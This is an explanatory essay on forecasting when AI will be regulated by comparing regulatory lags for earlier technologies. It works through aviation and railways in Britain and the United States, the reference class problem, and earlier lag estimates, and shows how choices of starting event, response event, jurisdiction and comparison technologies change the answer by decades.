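# How the choice of reference class shapes forecasts of when AI gets governed

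## How can past technologies be used to forecast when AI will be regulated?

One way to forecast when governments will regulate artificial intelligence (AI) is to look at how long they took to regulate earlier technologies. A forecaster picks a set of inventions, such as railways, radio and nuclear power, works out the typical gap between the year each one appeared and the year a government responded, and adds that gap to the year AI appeared. The method is appealing largely because it requires no theory of politics or knowledge of pending bills. But the forecaster must make several decisions about what to count, and these can change the forecast by decades.

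Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class. A forecast that rests on the record of similar cases takes the outside view. A forecast that rests on the details of the case at hand (the bills in committee, the lobbying, the latest accident) takes the inside view. The gap itself is the regulatory lag:

regulatory lag = year of the response event − year of the starting event

The lag is the time from a starting event, such as a technology's invention, first sale or first public use, to a response event, which is a government act. The response event could be a first statute (the first binding national law specific to the technology, however narrow), the creation of a dedicated regulator (a public body whose main job is to oversee the technology) or a comprehensive law (an enforceable law that covers the technology's main uses and risks). The lag is negative when the response event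 comes before the starting event.

Forecasters usually summarise a set of lags with the median, the middle value when the lags are sorted by size, because one very slow government can raise the average a lot but hardly changes the median. Some technologies have no lag yet because the response event has not happened. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the forecaster knows only the minimum lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments took 8, 15, 23 and 40 years to regulate four technologies and have not regulated a fifth after 30 years. Dropping the fifth gives a median of 19 years. Including it as "more than 30" gives a median of 23, because its lag will be longer than 23 years whatever its final value. Leaving out unregulated technologies therefore makes governments look faster than they are. Statistical methods for censored data can use the minimums properly.

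### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different records. A passenger who wants to know the chance that an aircraft will crash can look up the crash rate for all aircraft, for that model, or for that airline over the past ten years, and will find three different rates. The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (2nd ed., 1876), using the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and the chance that he would live to sixty-one. That chance could be estimated from the death rate of fifty-year-old Englishmen or from that of people with tuberculosis, and the two rates differ.

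Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, named the reference class problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For technologies, narrowness and reliability conflict. AI is a communications medium, a kind of software, an industrial machine and a military asset, and a class limited to technologies that are all four would have hardly any members, too few for reliable statistics.

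Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects rival definitions of probability as well as the one based on frequency. Anyone who derives probabilities from equally possible outcomes must decide how to divide up the outcomes. If probability is the support that evidence gives a claim, it depends on which evidence is included. Those who define it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result will get different answers depending on how they describe the set-up. Even personal degrees of belief face the problem once they have to be guided by observed frequencies or expert opinion. Hájek thinks some versions of these theories avoid it, but only because they explain so little about where probabilities come from that it is unclear why anyone should act on them.

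Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. John Smith then has one probability of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is a consumptive, and the two do not conflict. This removes a puzzle about what probabilities are, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which of them to act on. A forecaster who has to put one date on AI regulation still has to make that choice.

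### From building projects to technologies

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the outside view as a forecasting method. In the late 1970s they argued that people planning a task focus on its details and neglect how similar tasks turned out, so they underestimate costs, risks and completion times. They proposed showing planners the record of comparable cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned this into a procedure with the consultancy COWI, and Britain's Department for Transport issued it as guidance in 2004. The planner assembles a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project within that distribution.

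Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in October 2004, to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The business case put the cost at £320 million, including a £64 million reserve for surprises. From the record of earlier projects, the reviewers calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of holding, and one of £400 million an 80 per cent chance. They warned that both figures were probably too low, partly because the corrections they used were intended for projects at the decision to build, and Edinburgh had not got that far. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. The review had moved the estimate in the right direction but still fell well short, partly for the reason the reviewers had given.

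Even so, transport planners have advantages that a forecaster of AI regulation lacks. They can compare the final cost with the original budget for hundreds of road and rail projects. To decide whether tunnels belong in the same class as bridges, they can split the data and check whether the predictions improve. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone has to predict many individual cases together, but can't solve it for a single case. AI is a single case, and there are few past technologies to compare it with.

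When a reference class contains only a few past technologies, AI's lag could easily fall outside their range. Suppose five past technologies and AI were truly alike, so that only chance decided how their lags before regulation ranked. AI would then have a one in six chance of having the shortest lag and a one in six chance of having the longest, so it would fall outside the historical range a third of the time. With a hundred past projects in the class, that chance would drop to 2 in 101.

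The technologies are not truly alike, and their regulatory histories are not independent, because legislators copy earlier laws and neighbouring governments. Planners also know that their forecasts are usually too optimistic, and Flyvbjerg's procedure corrects for that. But nobody has a comparable set of past forecasts about the timing of regulation from which to learn the usual direction of error.

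### Aviation as a worked example

In 1903 the Wright brothers began what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, calls the modern era of powered flight. The lag from then to regulation is 17 years if measured to Britain's Air Navigation Act of 1920, 23 years if measured to the United States' Air Commerce Act of 1926, and 55 years if measured to the creation of the FAA in 1958. However, Britain had legislated on aviation well before 1920, and the United States had an aviation regulator well before 1958.

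Britain's first aviation statute was the Aerial Navigation Act of 2 June 1911, eight years after the Wrights' first flight. The Home Office had drafted a fuller bill in 1910 but found no parliamentary time for it. Then aeroplanes flew low over the crowds at the University Boat Race, an aircraft killed the French minister of war at an event in Paris, and the coronation of George V was a few weeks away. Hansard (1911), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that the Home Secretary, Winston Churchill, presented a short bill as "entirely incidental and emergency legislation". Its main clause let a minister ban flying over particular areas to protect the public, but set no rules on who could fly or in what aircraft.

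Churchill told the House that a fuller law must follow within two sessions of Parliament. This was an inside view from someone very close to the decision, and it was badly wrong. The two sessions ended before the First World War began, and the only further law they produced was a 1913 Act that allowed the government to fire on aircraft over prohibited areas. General rules came in 1919. The government set up a Department of Civil Aviation on 12 February, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*, and Parliament passed a new Act on 27 February, according to *Reconstruction*, a chapter from an old history of aeronautics. The London Gazette's *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (1919) required registration of aircraft, licences for crew and airworthiness certificates for passenger planes, and offenders faced up to six months in prison. Churchill signed the regulations as minister,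 eight years after his forecast. Britain already had a working system when the 1920 Act was passed, chiefly to give effect to an international convention.

The American record starts in 1908, when Kissimmee, Florida, passed an ordinance on the use of its airspace up to 25 miles above the ground. The town had no aeroplanes (Smithsonian magazine, *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes*), so the lag is negative if counted from the first aeroplane in Kissimmee. Connecticut followed on 8 June 1911 with a law on registering aircraft and licensing their operators. *Airborne Pioneers*, an article on Connecticut's history, calls this the world's first aviation law, though the British Act was six days older.

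The first national rules in the United States came by proclamation in February 1918, when the president prohibited private flying without a special licence from a joint army and navy board, according to HistoryCentral. This wartime security measure lapsed on 31 July 1919, according to the FAA chronology reproduced on the website aiREFORM. For nearly seven years after that, the federal government had no general system for licensing civilian pilots. Someone doing this calculation in 1920 would have had to enter the United States as a censored case, with the lag to its first general statute on aviation known only to be more than 17 years.

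The 1926 Act, urged on by an industry that wanted federal safety standards, ended the wait. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the first federal aviation regulator, reports that he issued the first regulations on the last day of that year, and that pilots and owners who applied in time could carry on as before until July 1927. A forecaster who counts to the date when the rules began to constrain existing pilots and owners would therefore record a wait of 24 years instead of 23.

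The Act also created an Aeronautics Branch inside the Department of Commerce, which the FAA describes as the first organisation responsible for regulating civil aviation. It is arguable whether the branch was a dedicated regulator, since three of its five main units sat within other bureaus, such as the Bureau of Lighthouses. The FAA also records that an independent agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, took over in 1938. The 55-year figure is therefore the wait for the present agency. The wait for a dedicated regulator was 23 years, or 35 if the regulator must also be independent.

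| Government act | Where | Year | Years after 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town ordinance | Kissimmee, Florida | 1908 | 5 |
| Aerial Navigation Act | Britain | 1911 | 8 |
| Registration and licensing law | Connecticut | 1911 | 8 |
| Wartime proclamation | United States | 1918 | 15 |
| Civil aviation department and general regulations | Britain | 1919 | 16 |
| Air Navigation Act | Britain | 1920 | 17 |
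| Air Commerce Act and Aeronautics Branch | United States | 1926 | 23 |
| Civil Aeronautics Authority | United States | 1938 | 35 |
| Federal Aviation Agency | United States | 1958 | 55 |

The table covers one technology and one starting year, yet the lag ranges from 5 to 55 years. Taking the median would be a mistake, because the rows measure the time to different events. Most of the spread comes from the choice of response event, but jurisdiction also matters and is easier to overlook. Britain passed its first statute regulating civil flying 8 years after the 1903 start, while the United States took 23 years. A forecast of when "AI will be regulated" that does not name a country leaves room for a difference that large.

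The choice of starting event matters as much. Scientific American's *Connecticut Proclaims Gustave Whitehead Flew before the Wright Brothers* reviews rival claims to the first powered flight and notes that the Montgolfier brothers' balloon carried people in 1783. Because the British regulations of 1919 covered balloons and even kites, a forecaster could count from that flight and get a lag of 136 years. A forecaster interested in public exposure could start much later. The RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1911* records that on 17 May 1911 a London firm began offering the public short flights at two guineas each. Parliament's first aviation statute followed sixteen days later, so the lag in whole years is zero.

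The last choice is which technologies to include. Aviation alone is a class of one, and which others belong with it depends on how it is described. It was a form of transport, a weapon, a danger to bystanders and an industry that lobbied for its own regulation, and each description groups it with different technologies that had different lags. A specification is a complete combination of starting event, response event, jurisdiction and set of technologies, and a forecast of this kind has no definite meaning until its author has fixed all four. Published estimates of the lag often disagree because they use different specifications.

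Applying these lags to AI requires choosing a starting event for AI too. If the count starts with the public release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Britain's 8-year lag gives 2030, the Air Commerce Act's 23-year lag gives 2045, and the FAA's 55-year lag gives 2077. But all three lags are measured from an inventor's first flight, while ChatGPT was a product that anyone could try. Its closer counterpart in aviation is the two-guinea flight of May 1911, which took place sixteen days before Britain's first statute.

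## What have earlier estimates of the lag found, and why do they disagree?

Few people have tried to measure regulatory lag, and their published estimates range from five months to seventy years. Much of that range arises because they specified the lag differently, though governments also differ in speed.

### Notes from 2013

One early attempt, *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), is a set of notes by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern looked for existing data and found very little. Almost all the research concerned industries that governments already regulated heavily, and it didn't measure how long governments took to write the rules. A 1979 study of car insurance, for example, measured how much rules slowed companies down. It found that price changes took 11 months in unregulated American states and 21 months in regulated ones.

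Gwern distinguished a "regulatory delay", the time a new technology waits for a government permission it needs, from a "regulatory lag", the time between a technology becoming feasible and a government reacting to it with rules. Most software needed no permission, so Gwern expected AI to produce a lag. Gwern estimated the lag at about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 6 for self-driving cars and more than 5 for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. The last two figures are minimums because, in June 2013, Gwern did not yet consider either technology properly regulated.

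The dates in the notes allow several other answers.

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Discovery of "blue boxes", mid-1960s | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | about 20 years |
| Hacking | Discovery of "blue boxes", mid-1960s | Fine for Julian Assange, 1995 | about 30 years |
| High-frequency trading | First feasible, 1998 | Trading-halt rules, June 2010 | 12 years |
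| High-frequency trading | Rapid growth, 2005 | Trading-halt rules, June 2010 | 5 years |
| High-frequency trading | "Flash crash", May 2010 | Trading-halt rules, June 2010 | about 1 month |
| Self-driving cars | Several robot cars finish a desert race, 2005 | Nevada's law, 2011 | 6 years |

Blue boxes were devices that tricked the telephone network into connecting free calls. Congress passed a computer fraud statute about 20 years after hackers discovered blue boxes, so Gwern's 30 years must extend into the 1990s, when courts still punished hackers lightly. The example in the notes is Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Police raided him in 1991, and he got off with a fine in 1995. But he was tried in Australia, so a count that ends with his fine uses events from two different countries.

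Estimates for high-frequency trading vary even more. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. By 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had published rules requiring exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Gwern thought the regulator's early rule changes did little about the underlying problem, and so did not count them as the end of the lag. One could also argue that the lag was zero because, as Oxford Law Blogs (2020) noted, trading algorithms are in theory subject to the same regulations as the human brokers who start them.

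Nevada's 2011 law, which Google had lobbied for, is hard to classify for a different reason. It required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing self-driving cars. The six years were a lag if such cars were already legal, but a delay, in Gwern's terms, if they were illegal until the law permitted them. The 2013 notes quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that driverless cars were illegal in all fifty states. They also quote Bryant Walker Smith, who taught a course on the subject at Stanford Law School and reasoned that the cars were probably legal because everything is permitted unless prohibited. Gwern counted a lag and treated six years as a minimum, apparently because the early state laws didn't settle who would pay after a crash.

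From these cases Gwern concluded that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles, so an AI takeoff, meaning a rise to capabilities far beyond human ones, could last half a decade or more without meaningful political control. Three cases, two of them unfinished, are thin support for that. Gwern also excluded nuclear weapons because they were developed under government control and no meaningful global control followed. Their lag would be very short if the response event is a national law, but still censored, meaning the event has not yet happened, if it is a global one.

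One reader of the post proposed aviation as another case, with a lag of 17 to 23 years, but based the lower figure on Britain's Act of 1920 and overlooked the Act of 1911. Another expected regulation of consumer drones to settle much faster than regulation of aircraft had, since the drones were only then maturing. A third disagreed about the starting date for drones. This commenter wanted to know how well governments cope with new threats, and so would count from the first major military use, or from the first year when a civilian could cheaply buy a drone able to carry a weapon.

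The Federal Aviation Administration's general rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, about 6 years after camera drones for hobbyists reached the mass market and 15 years after the United States began using armed drones in Afghanistan. Either starting point can be right, depending on whether the forecaster cares about consumer products or threats. One commenter doubted that forecasters could learn much about AI from the 15-year lag, arguing that governments mostly regulate such threats out of a general wish for control, not for safety.

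### Measuring AI one capability at a time

In 2026 another LessWrong contributor measured the lag for AI itself, using six milestones, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a milestone for self-driving vehicles and one for software that predicts protein structures. For each milestone the contributor looked for three dates in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States: when the capability arrived (T0), when the government first formally recognised it (T1), and when the first binding rule on it took effect (T2).

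recognition lag = T1 − T0

response lag = T2 − T1

total lag = T2 − T0

The data run from 2017 to the end of 2025, and any milestone without a binding rule by then is censored. The analyst reported two versions of the median total lag, one of which merged milestones.

| Jurisdiction | Median total lag | Median with milestones collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| European Union | 32.1 to 62.2 months | at least 62 months |
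| United Kingdom | not reached by end of 2025 | not reached by end of 2025 |
| United States | not reached by end of 2025 | not reached by end of 2025 |

China is fastest in both versions, but its median lag is three times as long in one as in the other. Counting milestones differently can produce such a gap even when the government's actions are the same. For example, a law might cover three language models released 36, 8 and 5 months before it took effect. If each model is a separate milestone, the median lag is 8 months. If the three are one technology that began with the oldest model, the lag is 36 months.

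The EU's range seems to have a similar origin. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the release of ChatGPT and 62 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, an earlier language model, in May 2020. These intervals match the two ends of the range, which suggests that its width comes more from the choice of starting model than from doubt about what the EU did.

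The UK and the US have no median because too few of the milestones had a binding rule in force when the data ended. Some individual lags were still short. The analyst put the lag for self-driving vehicles at 24 months in the US and nine and a half in China. The American figure is a third of Gwern's minimum for the same technology, mainly because the newer data measure the lag from 2017, long after the desert race. Nevada's law also predates 2017, so counting a state statute as the response would give a negative lag. No jurisdiction had a binding rule specifically for protein-prediction tools such as AlphaFold 2, which could have uses in biological weapons.

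The data also make governments appear to be speeding up, because when one law covers several capabilities, a capability that arrives a month later has a lag one month shorter. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and five months after GPT-4's. The same rules covered both models, so the difference of three and a half months is the gap between their releases.

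The end of the observation period in December 2025 adds to this effect. By then, a capability from early 2017 could have a completed lag of almost nine years, but the lag for GPT-4, released in March 2023, could be at most 33 months. If capabilities still ungoverned at that date are excluded as censored, the recent lags that remain have to be short. The analyst acknowledged that the apparent acceleration was probably an artefact, and noted that the AI Act covered several older capabilities at once.

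Another finding was that governments recognise capabilities fairly quickly but take a long time to make binding rules. This depends heavily on what counts as recognition. The analyst used April 2021, when the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, as the recognition date (T1) for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gives recognition lags of minus 19 and minus 23 months. But according to Verfassungsblog (2023), that draft did not anticipate large language models and addressed only AI systems designed for specific purposes. EU negotiators were still fighting over the most capable general models in the last weeks of the talks. A stricter coder would choose a later T1, which would lengthen the recognition lag and shorten the response lag by the same amount, leaving the total lag unchanged.

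T2 is just as flexible. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act 373 days after ChatGPT's release, and the rules for general-purpose models followed at 32 months. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, reports that after an amendment in July 2026 the main requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, which is 60 or 68 months after ChatGPT's release. The lag for the same Act, measured from the same event, can therefore be 12, 32, 60 or 68 months.

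### Set against older technologies

The 2026 analyst called AI's timelines compressed by historical standards, comparing them with lags of 23 and 55 years for aviation and 58 years for the telephone (from the first patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission). The lag for nuclear power was 4 years, or 33 if measured to the creation of an independent safety regulator.

This comparison is much less even than it looks, because the historical lags start with the invention of a whole technology, while the AI lags start with a particular product or capability. Treating aviation like AI would mean restarting the clock for each new type of aircraft, and most types since 1926 have been subject to American federal rules from their first flight. The lags also end at different kinds of events. The analyst stopped at the first binding rule for AI, but at the creation of an agency that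 still exists for the telephone. Congress had already put telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, in 1910, and counting to that date would cut the telephone lag from 58 years to 34.

For nuclear power, the analyst gives two lags, 4 years and 33 years. Both start in 1942, with the first controlled chain reaction. The shorter one ends with the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the technology under government control, and the longer one ends in 1975, when an independent safety regulator began work. A forecaster who does not count the 1946 Act as regulation could therefore get a lag about eight times as long from the same dates.

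People who summarise such numbers can easily leave out their definitions. For example, the entry on how institutions adapt to AI in Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that covers AI governance, summarises the historical record as a regulatory lag of 15 to 70 years, but its key insight is that institutions typically lag technology by 5 to 15 years. The first range may refer to complete regulation and the second to some institutional adjustment, but the entry's data record lists no sources that would settle this. A forecaster could cite the entry for almost any lag between 5 and 70 years.

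### Does law really lag behind technology?

Legal scholars have written for decades about slow regulation, which they call the pacing problem, but they have mostly not tried to measure the lag in years. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that technologies were developing ever faster while the institutions overseeing them were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, agencies were bogged down in their own procedures, and courts took years to decide cases. As a result, some technologies had outdated rules and others had none.

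Regulators have said much the same about themselves. The Bridge (2018) quoted a 2016 speech on drones by Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, who said that innovation "moves at the speed of imagination" and government at "the speed of government". The Department of Transportation warned soon afterwards that driverless cars might outpace its usual ways of making rules. Such statements are good evidence that officials find it hard to keep up, but they do not estimate the lag, and officials seeking new powers or more staff have a reason to stress the difficulty.

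The Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, questioned the picture of a race between law and technology. It treats both as things that have reached some measurable stage of progress, so that one can be ahead of the other, and she found nothing in the literature to justify that. She still thought the picture contained an insight, because new technologies do cause legal problems, and she sorted these into four types:

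- People may want a new law to ban, restrict or encourage the technology.
- It may be unclear how existing law applies to it.
- Existing rules may cover conduct they were never aimed at, or miss conduct they should cover.
- An old rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

Only the first type leads directly to the events that lag estimates count, such as a first statute or a dedicated regulator. Courts often deal with the others. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the state's supreme court held that the embryos were neither children nor property. The law had responded to in vitro fertilisation, but someone looking for a statute would have recorded nothing. In 1970, an amendment to the federal rules of civil procedure made clear that parties to a lawsuit could demand each other's computer data, but hardly anyone would date US regulation of computers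 to that year.

Many technologies need no legal response, such as the electric can opener, an example Bennett Moses gives. Entering it as a censored case, as if a law were overdue, would make governments look slower than they are. To handle unregulated technologies properly, a forecaster would need to decide which ones called for a law, and people disagree about that for both political and factual reasons.

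She also argued that careful drafting cannot remove the problem, because legislators cannot foresee every new thing their words might later apply to. The EU's experience with language models fits this argument well. A single lag is therefore a poor description of a technology that keeps changing, since a government can respond to AI as it stands and have to start again a year later.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should not try to keep up with technology at all. He thinks the general law of contract, injury and fraud already covers most of what new technologies do, and that legislatures tend to act too early, out of fear. He traces a cycle of wonder, alarm and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. He agrees with Marchant that agencies are slow to update their rules. Marchant therefore looks for new legal tools, but Dickinson would avoid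 writing rules for specific technologies because they will soon be out of date.

If Dickinson is right about general law, AI can be governed without an AI statute, and most published lags measure only the wait for AI-specific law. Italy's data protection authority, for example, used existing privacy law to act against ChatGPT within about 120 days. Dickinson's evidence that lawmakers act quickly is weaker. He cites more than 150 AI bills in the US Congress of 2023–24, but the number of proposals shows how many legislators wanted to act and doesn't measure how soon Congress did.

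### Better measures

Liu, who works on robotics policy in Shenzhen, has proposed replacing the single lag with several. The proposal concerns embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and much of it is about effects on workers. The observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where the machines are in use and how they affect jobs. The institutional lag runs from a verified sign of trouble to a substantive response. The distributive lag runs from measurable harm to wages, hours or regional employment to when help reaches the people affected.

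Liu also specifies that a lag ends when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, funds an adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations don't count. This definition is clearer than most of those above, but it is easier to meet than the 2026 analyst's T2, since a government could end the lag by opening a review that never led to a rule. Liu would report each lag together with its coverage, because a government that responds within weeks to the robots it knows about may still be far behind if companies report only a small share of them.

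Liu presents no measured lags and describes the proposal's numerical triggers as untested illustrations. A forecaster also could not easily use the indicators to build a reference class of past technologies, because few governments recorded when they first had reliable information about how railways or radio affected people's jobs.

No peer-reviewed study seems to have compared AI's regulatory timeline with those of earlier technologies by one consistent method, and the 2026 analyst reported that none existed. Little evidence therefore supports confident claims about how AI compares with those technologies. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a way of classifying AI laws, warns that blurred definitions of "AI regulation" mislead the public, but also states that AI governance has moved from voluntary guidelines to binding rules at "an unprecedented pace". That claim is wrong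 on at least one matched comparison. China's first binding rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT became publicly available, whereas Britain passed its first aviation statute sixteen days after a London firm began selling flights.

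## How long did railways and radio take to be regulated?

Railways and radio often appear in historical comparisons with AI, and both have well-documented legal histories. Historians mostly agree on the dates of the inventions and laws, but less on when either technology began or which law finally regulated it. Depending on the choice of starting point and law, the lags in the tables below range from −16 to 102 years.

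### When railways began

In February 1804 the engineer Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on a tramway at the Penydarren ironworks in south Wales. It pulled ten tons of iron over nine miles, but its weight broke the cast-iron rails, and the works went back to horses. A forecaster who measures the time from invention to regulation would start in 1804, although governments had very little steam traffic to regulate for the next two decades.

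The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in north-east England in 1825. *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), by the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator, gives that year for the world's first locomotive-pulled passenger railway. But the company's locomotives mostly pulled coal, and horses drew most of its passenger coaches until 1833. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in September 1830, used steam for both passengers and goods and ran to a timetable, so it is the better choice for counting from the first full public service.

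The year 1830 is also a reasonable starting date for the United States, as the point at which railways became a business that a legislature might want to control. A South Carolina company began a regular steam passenger service on Christmas Day that year. The country had 23 miles of railway in operation in 1830, according to a January 1886 report by the Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce.

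### Britain: 10 years, or 59

Parliament passed railway laws before Britain had steam railways. A company that wanted to build a line across other people's land needed its own Act. The Stockton and Darlington got one in 1821, and a second Act in 1823, two years before the line opened, allowed it to use locomotives and carry passengers. Counting these company Acts would make the British lag negative, but most people leave them out because each one applied to a single company.

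The earliest laws for railways in general were narrow. An 1838 Act let the Post Office require companies to carry the mail, and an 1839 Act, which the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842* mentions, dealt with level crossings. Since a first statute can have any scope, the mail law should probably count, which gives a lag of 8 years from 1830.

The usual choice is the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, which became law on 10 August that year and gives a lag of 10 years. It required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line, and fined them £20 a day if they didn't. The Board could demand figures on traffic, charges and accidents causing injury. It could also strike down a company's by-laws and send inspectors, but nobody who had been a director or officer of a railway company within the past year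 was eligible to be one.

Until 1842, however, an inspector who thought a new line dangerous could not keep it closed. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* let the Board postpone an opening for as long as inspectors kept reporting that the line was unsafe. If a forecaster thinks regulation begins when an official can refuse permission, the lag is 12 years.

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* regulated the railway business more closely. New companies, and existing ones that sought more powers from Parliament, had to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday. It had to average at least 12 miles an hour, stop at every station where passengers wanted it to, provide seats and protection from the weather, and charge no more than a penny a mile. The Act also let the Treasury cut a new line's charges after 21 years if its profits had reached 10 per cent, or buy the line.

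This law was less comprehensive than its main clauses suggest, so someone reading only those clauses might wrongly record a 14-year lag for comprehensive regulation. The clauses on charges and purchase exempted lines that Parliament had already authorised, and the Treasury could not use either power until Parliament passed another Act. The Treasury never used them, and the state took over the railways in 1948 under a different law.

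Britain took much longer to compel the companies to fit safety equipment. In June 1889 a collision near Armagh, in Ireland, killed 80 people and injured 260, according to the Office of Rail and Road. Parliament responded that summer with the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*. The Board of Trade could now order three things on passenger lines:

- the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of track
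- interlocking, which links points and signals so that they can't contradict each other
- continuous brakes, which work on every vehicle in the train and come on by themselves if the connection fails

This Act came 59 years after 1830, although a company had no legal duty to fit anything until it received an order.

The 1889 Act let the Board of Trade order companies to interlock their points (switches), which also makes it a counterexample to a common reading of this history. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that governments "didn't regulate the railroad tracks and switches" but only the effects of using them, such as rates and worker safety. The Act regulated switches, certainly with the aim of preventing deaths, so the distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its effects is less clear than Brookings suggests.

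Safety regulation took longer to cover railway workers than passengers. The Office of Rail and Road records 788 deaths among railway workers in 1874, but inspectors did not gain formal powers to investigate accidents to staff until 1900, 70 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened.

The date of Britain's first dedicated regulator is equally debatable. The inspectors of 1840 oversaw only railways, but they belonged to a department with many other duties. Parliament created separate Commissioners of Railways in 1846 and abolished them in 1851. A new Railway Commission, which settled disputes over rates and traffic, followed in 1873. Counting from 1830, the lag is therefore 10, 16 or 43 years, depending on which body is treated as the first dedicated regulator.

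### The United States: 57 years, or 9

American railways were also subject to law from the start, because states had to charter them. A charter often specified the company's routes and charges (Kanazawa and Noll 1994, *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*). Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio in 1827, three years before public steam service began, so counting charters as regulation gives a lag of minus 3 years.

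Charters later made regulation harder. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a corporate charter was a contract, which a state could not change alone. Unless a state had reserved the right to amend its charters, it could be bound by the terms it had agreed to when it was desperate for a railway. The Senate Select Committee attributed much of the early inaction to this desperation, since the question then was "how to get railroads, not how to control them".

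State commissions nevertheless appeared early. Connecticut set one up in 1832 to check that a single company was keeping to its charter, and closed it when the job was done. The board that Rhode Island appointed on 14 June 1839 was the first of its kind, according to an extract in Blackwell's listing for *The Act to Regulate Commerce and Supplemental Acts*. New Hampshire followed in 1844. Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions* says that the older commissions dealt mainly with where and how companies built their lines and had no authority over the companies' relations with the public. Rhode Island's board was an exception, at least on paper, because it could examine any railway's dealings and was meant partly to secure equal treatment for passengers and freight.

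More influential commissions came after the Civil War. The Massachusetts commission of 1869 could mostly only make recommendations. Crafts saw this as a strength, because the commissioners had to give reasons that would persuade the public, and companies knew that the legislature could turn a rejected recommendation into law. The senators who investigated in 1885 found that the commission had never needed a court to enforce its decisions on rates.

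The Illinois commission, created in 1871, had legal force. Kanazawa and Noll call it the first permanent state agency for economic regulation. From 1873 it drew up maximum rates for each railway, and a company that repeatedly broke the rules on unjust discrimination faced fines of up to $25,000. The railways refused to accept the rates, and the courts did not finally settle whether the law was valid until 1880. A forecaster could therefore count 39 years to an advisory body that companies usually obeyed, 41 to a regulator they resisted, or 50 to the end of the resistance.

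The Illinois law was one of the Granger laws, which Midwestern states passed under pressure from farmers who depended on a single railway and paid it high rates. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld a state's power to regulate private property "clothed with a public interest". *Munn* concerned grain warehouses, but the court applied the same reasoning to railways in cases it decided alongside it. According to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*, states could regulate railway charges within their own territory if there was no federal law on the subject.

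That lasted less than ten years. In October 1886, in the *Wabash* case, the court ruled that Illinois could not control the price of any part of a journey that crossed a state line. The ruling put much long-distance traffic outside state control, and no federal rule replaced the states' rules. Congress had already debated a railway law for over a decade, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*, and it passed one within months of the ruling.

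The Interstate Commerce Act became law on 4 February 1887, 57 years after public steam service began. It required "reasonable and just" charges, banned secret rebates to favoured customers, and made companies publish their rates. It also created a dedicated regulator, the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission. National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the law as "not very effective", partly because some of its provisions encouraged competition while others penalised it. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to set rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let it set maximum rates after a complaint and made its orders take effect unless a court suspended them. If a comprehensive law must include effective price control, the American lag is 76 years.

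Railway safety was regulated on a separate timetable. The Federal Railroad Administration, today's safety regulator, dates the first substantive federal safety requirements to the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. The act was meant to protect employees and travelers, and it gave companies until January 1898 to fit power brakes and automatic couplers, which spared workers from standing between moving cars to join them. Hard economic times delayed full effect until 1900. Counted from 1830, the lag is 63 years to the statute and 70 years to the date when companies had to comply fully.

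### How much of the difference is the country?

Steam railway services began in Britain and the United States in 1830. Britain passed its first general railway Act 10 years later and the United States 57 years later, so a forecaster who asks how long railways took to be regulated can get two answers 47 years apart for the same technology.

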